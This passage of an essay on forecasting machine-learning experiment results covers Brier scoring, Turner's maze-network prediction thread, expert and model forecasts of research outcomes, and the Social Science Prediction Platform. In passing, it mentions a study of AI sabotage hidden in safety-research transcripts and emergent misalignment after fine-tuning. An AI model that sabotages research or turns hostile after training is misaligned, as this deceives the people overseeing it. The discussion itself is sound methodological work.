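The check on learning matters because a model that learned nothing would also fail the reversed questions. Choosing the settings by same-order accuracy prevents the team from searching for settings that make reversal fail.

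The published results would have supported the hypothesis. But if the team had set the check at 60%, which would have seemed just as reasonable, the facts with the name first wouldn't have counted, because same-order accuracy on them was only 50%. The team would have had to report and defend a change to the plan. A pilot run on different facts could have revealed the problem before the team registered the plan.

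Even if every author had entered 95%, the registration would show only that they trusted what they had seen with the mayor of Icardsville. To test whether the failure was predictable, they would have had to remove that observation from the design, show the rest to people who hadn't heard about it, and ask for probabilities without saying which result the team expected.

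## Forecasts of individual machine-learning results

People have occasionally assigned probabilities to the possible results of a particular machine-learning experiment before they knew the results. The best-documented case involves a network that plays a maze game, not a language model. Most forecasts of how fine-tuning will change a language model have come from other AI systems.

### Scoring a probability

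Suppose forecasters are asked whether a fine-tuned model will be able to reverse the facts it learned. It fails, so the outcome counts as 0. A forecaster who gave success a probability of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.8², or 0.64, and one who gave it 0.3 scores 0.09. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If the model had succeeded, the scores would have been 0.04, 0.49 and 0.25.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. The second term comes from chance, so no forecaster can remove it. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time expects a score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

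Forecasters' scores mean little until they have answered many questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will score worse than one who says 50% if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Over ten independent questions like this, the better forecaster still has a 15% chance of a worse average score and a 20% chance of a tie. Over a hundred, the chance of a worse average is about 1%.

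The questions also have to be independent. Asking whether GPT-3 will reverse each of a hundred invented facts is close to asking one question, because the same cause determines all the answers. Forecasters can get good scores by choosing easy questions, such as whether training on reversed text would help with reversal, so everyone should answer the same questions for a fair comparison.

### The maze network

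In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers to predict what his team had found in a small network that moves a mouse through a maze. In training, the network received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner. It could have learned to look for cheese, to go to the top right, or to do some mixture of the two. The team tested it with the cheese in other places and looked for ways to control the mouse by editing the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

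The team had recorded its own predictions throughout the project. Turner gave readers a long questionnaire and encouraged them to post their answers before reading anyone else's. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and told readers not to infer anything from his decision to share the work. Evans's colleagues had no such assurance when he polled them about latent inference.

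The table shows some of the probabilities that five respondents gave. The last two columns are about whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of random mazes, by editing only a small share of the activations.

| Respondent | The network plans towards a single goal | Steerable by editing at most 0.01% | Steerable by editing at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
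| A | "Would be surprising", no figure | 15% | 25% |
| B | 0.5% | 35% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| E | 80% | 1% | 90% |

Respondent A had already talked to the team about its results and tried to answer as if they hadn't. Respondent E had recently studied a similar game-playing network and may have answered late. However, they gave 80% probability to the wrong answer, which suggests that they hadn't read the results.

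Less than two weeks after the call, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues reported in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) that the network had not learned just one goal, as "recent predictors expected". On the question of whether the network planned towards one goal "in some reasonable sense", B, C and D score 0.01 or less and E scores 0.64. But the team decided the outcome itself, and the wording left it a lot of room for judgement. The team also favoured shard theory, which holds that a trained agent has several influences that different situations activate. Some other questions asked what the team would conclude, and B answered two of those with "conclude what you want".

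The steering result was more striking but is harder to score. The team could draw the mouse towards a chosen place by changing a single activation out of tens of thousands, far fewer than most respondents thought would probably be enough. This worked reliably when the place was in the upper right and less well elsewhere, but the team hadn't measured how often it worked, so it is unclear whether the edit met the 75% condition. E's forecast of 1% gets the worst score of the five, 0.98, if the edit met the condition and the best score if it didn't.

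D also answered more detailed questions about when the mouse would take the cheese at a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The team later fitted a regression on 8,000 random mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, which makes these answers easier to score.

| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese... | D's forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
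| the closer the cheese is to the top right | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect | 0.01 |
| the fewer steps there are from the fork to the cheese | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| the closer the cheese is to the fork in a straight line | 70% | Probably | 0.09 |
| the closer the fork is to the top right | 35% | No | 0.12 |

D's average of 0.07 is good, but four related questions are far too few to show skill. The team had expected the last statement to be true, but the regression showed the opposite. Peli Grietzer and Turner did a more thorough analysis and found that the reversed effect was a statistical artifact and that the evidence for the straight-line effect was weak. D's score on the last question stays the same, because the statement is false whether the effect is reversed or absent.

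The team said it would review its predictions in a later post, but there doesn't seem to be a published tally of how the respondents did. The team also didn't record a prediction for every experiment, including the one that produced the steering result. Turner had a hunch that he could move the mouse by moving the positive values in one part of the network, and "in a fit of passion" he tested it before writing down a probability.

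Turner did record a probability for a larger claim, that similar edits could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He gave it 60% early in the project, lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023 after some related edits failed, and raised it to 65% five days later. After Anthropic demonstrated this kind of editing with Golden Gate Claude, he returned to the thread and called his early forecast "extremely prescient". If the claim came true, the squared errors of his three forecasts are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12. The early forecast was reasonably good and is clearly documented, but a forecaster who revises an estimate twice can later cite the best one. Turner also remembered predicting that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models, which is vaguer than the claim he had published.

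### Experts choosing between two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested more people on more experiments. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results from the descriptions. They then asked people which method had done better on most of the original paper's benchmarks.

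Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in total, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Picking the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact raised this only to 60.0%.

The researchers' individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises this figure. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The experts apparently had little shared sense of which ideas would work, rather than a shared mistaken theory.

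Wen and colleagues built an AI system that did better than the experts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. It got 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs, seven more pairs than the experts got right, and 77% on the full set of 1,585. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset, so the experts might have done better on the rest, as the system did.

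Without this fine-tuning, leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the finding that models can learn the task. Small models trained for that paper matched or beat the leading models at picking the more successful of two ideas.

The pairs of ideas had all been published, so the experts were predicting results that already existed but that they hadn't been shown. Wen and colleagues excluded three answers from people who had read about both ideas in a pair. They also tried their system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, where it got 63.6% right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

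These results are only indirect evidence about out-of-context generalization. Someone may be unable to predict which of two similar methods will score higher, yet correctly predict that a model trained on "A is B" won't infer "B is A". The experts also picked a method without giving a probability, so guesses count the same as confident predictions, and their answers have no meaningful Brier score.

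In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers predicted the results of each of six ordinary experiments before it was run. They were often wrong, even though each group included the person running the experiment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures agreement about which research is worth doing, rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. The labels don't depend on carrying out any of the proposals, so even complete agreement wouldn't show that researchers can predict what the experiments would find. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them and discussed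 their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then kept the pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt confident and saw a clear difference. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

By 2026 researchers were testing whether AI systems can predict the side effects of fine-tuning from the training data. Chen and colleagues built over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They gave leading language models 100 of the training examples, a description of the model to be trained and a definition of the failure, and asked for the probability of that failure.

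The leading models were poor at forecasting individual results. One measure is how often a model gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues also asked models to predict how they themselves would behave after training. Those models scored 0.45, so predicting their own behaviour gave them no visible advantage. However, they were also weaker than the other forecasters, which may fully explain the result.

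Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem up:

1. An AI system searches the dataset and reports any harmful patterns in it.
2. Another reads the report and rates how strongly the data pushes towards the failure in question, and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour in general.
3. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure arose in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

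This forecaster scored 0.80 for ranking cases from datasets and models it had not seen before, and its Brier score was 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew this rate and always predicted 22% would have a Brier score of 0.17, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same ratings and rates but not the statistical model, ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785. However, its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

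Chen and colleagues also found that the dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of failure, so 16 questions about the same dataset are far from 16 independent tests. The forecaster learned from the results of earlier fine-tuning runs, and researchers already knew about emergent misalignment, so its success in 2026 doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the insecure-code result in 2024.

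The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) summarized a training set as an average of a model's internal activity, fed this back into the model before fine-tuning, and observed how its behaviour changed. In one test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, and after fine-tuning it appeared 63.4% of the time. Methods that looked only at the keywords or meaning of the data predicted 0%. The 23.2% forecast was a useful warning, but it wrongly implied that the rate would stay below 50%. On two smaller models, prediction took between 10% and 27% of the computing time that fine-tuning did.

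For *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers trained models on a behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, in one domain and measured how far it spread to another. For a given pair of domains, roughly the same line related how well a model learned the behaviour to how far it spread, across model families, sizes and common training settings. Researchers can use a line measured on older models to predict the spread in a new one, but only after they train the new model and measure how well it learned the behaviour. The line applies to training that updates the whole model, and the researchers treat updating only a few layers as a separate case.

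*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how training shifts a model's broad values, instead of tracing the influence of each training example. All these methods need someone to name the behaviour or value in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour, but leave this to future work.

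Forecasts of benchmark scores mostly extend a known pattern rather than predict what a model will learn from a new kind of training. Evans's 2024 estimate of when models would reach the maximum score on his team's benchmark is one example. In *TuneAhead* (2026), Luo, Long and colleagues predicted a fine-tuned model's performance from features of the data and a short trial run, and tested their method on more than 1,300 runs. People find even these forecasts hard. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven PhD students made 140 predictions of accuracy scores from written descriptions of the tests. They missed by 19.6 points on average, while guessing the mean every time would have missed by 21.7. More information doesn't always help AI forecasters. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 predicted how far a model's training error would fall by the end of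 a run. On one set of runs that passed through their data several times, telling it the number of passes led it to predict 2.7 times the actual fall, usually citing memorization or overfitting.

### How social scientists collect forecasts

Economists have collected human forecasts on a much larger scale. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 experts to forecast the results of 15 of the 18 treatments in an online experiment on what motivates people to work at a task. The experiment had nearly 10,000 participants. DellaVigna and Pope pointed out that researchers did not usually record such forecasts, so nobody knew much about whose forecasts to trust.

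The two economists and Eva Vivalt later announced a permanent website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Researchers post a description of their study and a survey, and anyone who signs up can predict the results. The platform had collected 76,313 predictions by the time it had 150 studies. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* presents it as an answer to an old complaint that people judge a finding's novelty only after they know the finding, when hindsight bias has already affected them.

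DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, while expertise in the particular field made no difference. Forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that some people were consistently good, which they could do only because the same people had forecast many studies. (They had put their own study on the platform too, and asked people to predict how accurate its forecasters would turn out to be.)

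This evidence may not apply to machine learning. Evans's colleagues, for example, mostly expected latent inference to fail, so they underestimated an effect. But the evidence is a reason to be wary of treating a specialist's confidence about fine-tuning as a sign of accuracy.

### What would carry over to fine-tuning experiments

The platform's most useful feature is probably its time stamps. Katie Hoeberling, who worked on the platform, says it records when people made their forecasts and when the researchers first saw them. The first date shows that the forecasts came before the results. The second matters when researchers can still change the design. A team that learns everyone expects its model to fail could keep adjusting the training until the model succeeds, and the second date would show whether the team had seen the forecasts by then.

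The average forecast can also serve as a baseline. A null result, in which a treatment has no effect, is hard to publish because readers can say that they expected it. BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*, a page from the Berkeley research-transparency group that supported the platform, proposes comparing such results with what experts predicted. If fifty researchers had given an average probability of 85% that GPT-3 would reverse invented facts, it would have been hard to call its failure obvious, whereas an average of 10% would have made it hard to defend the phrase "a surprising failure".

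The platform also recruited a panel of more than 90 academics who were paid to answer its surveys regularly. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform newsletters, each survey then received over 60 predictions. A panel like this would solve two problems with forum threads. Its members would answer every question, including dull ones, so the forecasts would not depend on who felt like commenting, and they would answer enough questions for their scores to show how well they forecast. Fine-tuning experiments are well suited to this because a panel could see dozens of results in a few months, whereas a field experiment on poverty can take years.

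Researchers need a reason to submit their experiments, and the platform has found partners to encourage them. The *Journal of Development Economics* suggests that authors collect forecasts after it accepts their study but before they have outcome data. The preregistration workshops at NeurIPS also had a gap between acceptance and results, and could have asked reviewers for probabilities with almost no extra work.

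The wording of the questions would need some testing. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that survey format mostly made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when a slider covered a wider range. A slider for reversal accuracy would naturally run to 100%, which could inflate forecasts when the true accuracy was close to zero. Asking for the probability of passing a fixed threshold avoids this problem. The maze questionnaire also suggests that the threshold should be something the team will actually measure.

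One of Turner's readers recommended conditional forecasts, such as "If my assumption holds, I expect this result, and if not, that one." Someone who makes only one prediction can explain away a failure and keep their favorite assumption. Nanda's argument about the reversal curse could have used conditional forecasts, one for each way a model might store a fact. A forecaster would then give a probability for each assumption as well as for the result.

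Some of the platform's practices would not suit fine-tuning experiments. Its surveys often stay open for weeks or months. Outsiders can't repeat a cash-transfer programme in that time, but they can fine-tune a model in an afternoon. A survey about fine-tuning should therefore close within days, or ask forecasters whether they have tried the experiment. Researchers would also have to report results for every experiment on the list. A third of the first 100 social science projects had no results when DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed them, which is understandable for slow fieldwork. If a fine-tuning run still had no result after a year, that would suggest the team had dropped it because it was uninteresting.

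Results like emergent misalignment are the hardest to survey forecasts of, because nobody would have known what to ask. Turner's questionnaire began with open questions about how the network would behave, before listing any outcomes. A survey on the insecure-code experiment could have done the same by describing the training data and asking what else about the model would change. If fifty people had written answers and none had mentioned hostility to humans, that would have been much better evidence that the result was unexpected than ratings of outcomes the team had chosen after seeing it.
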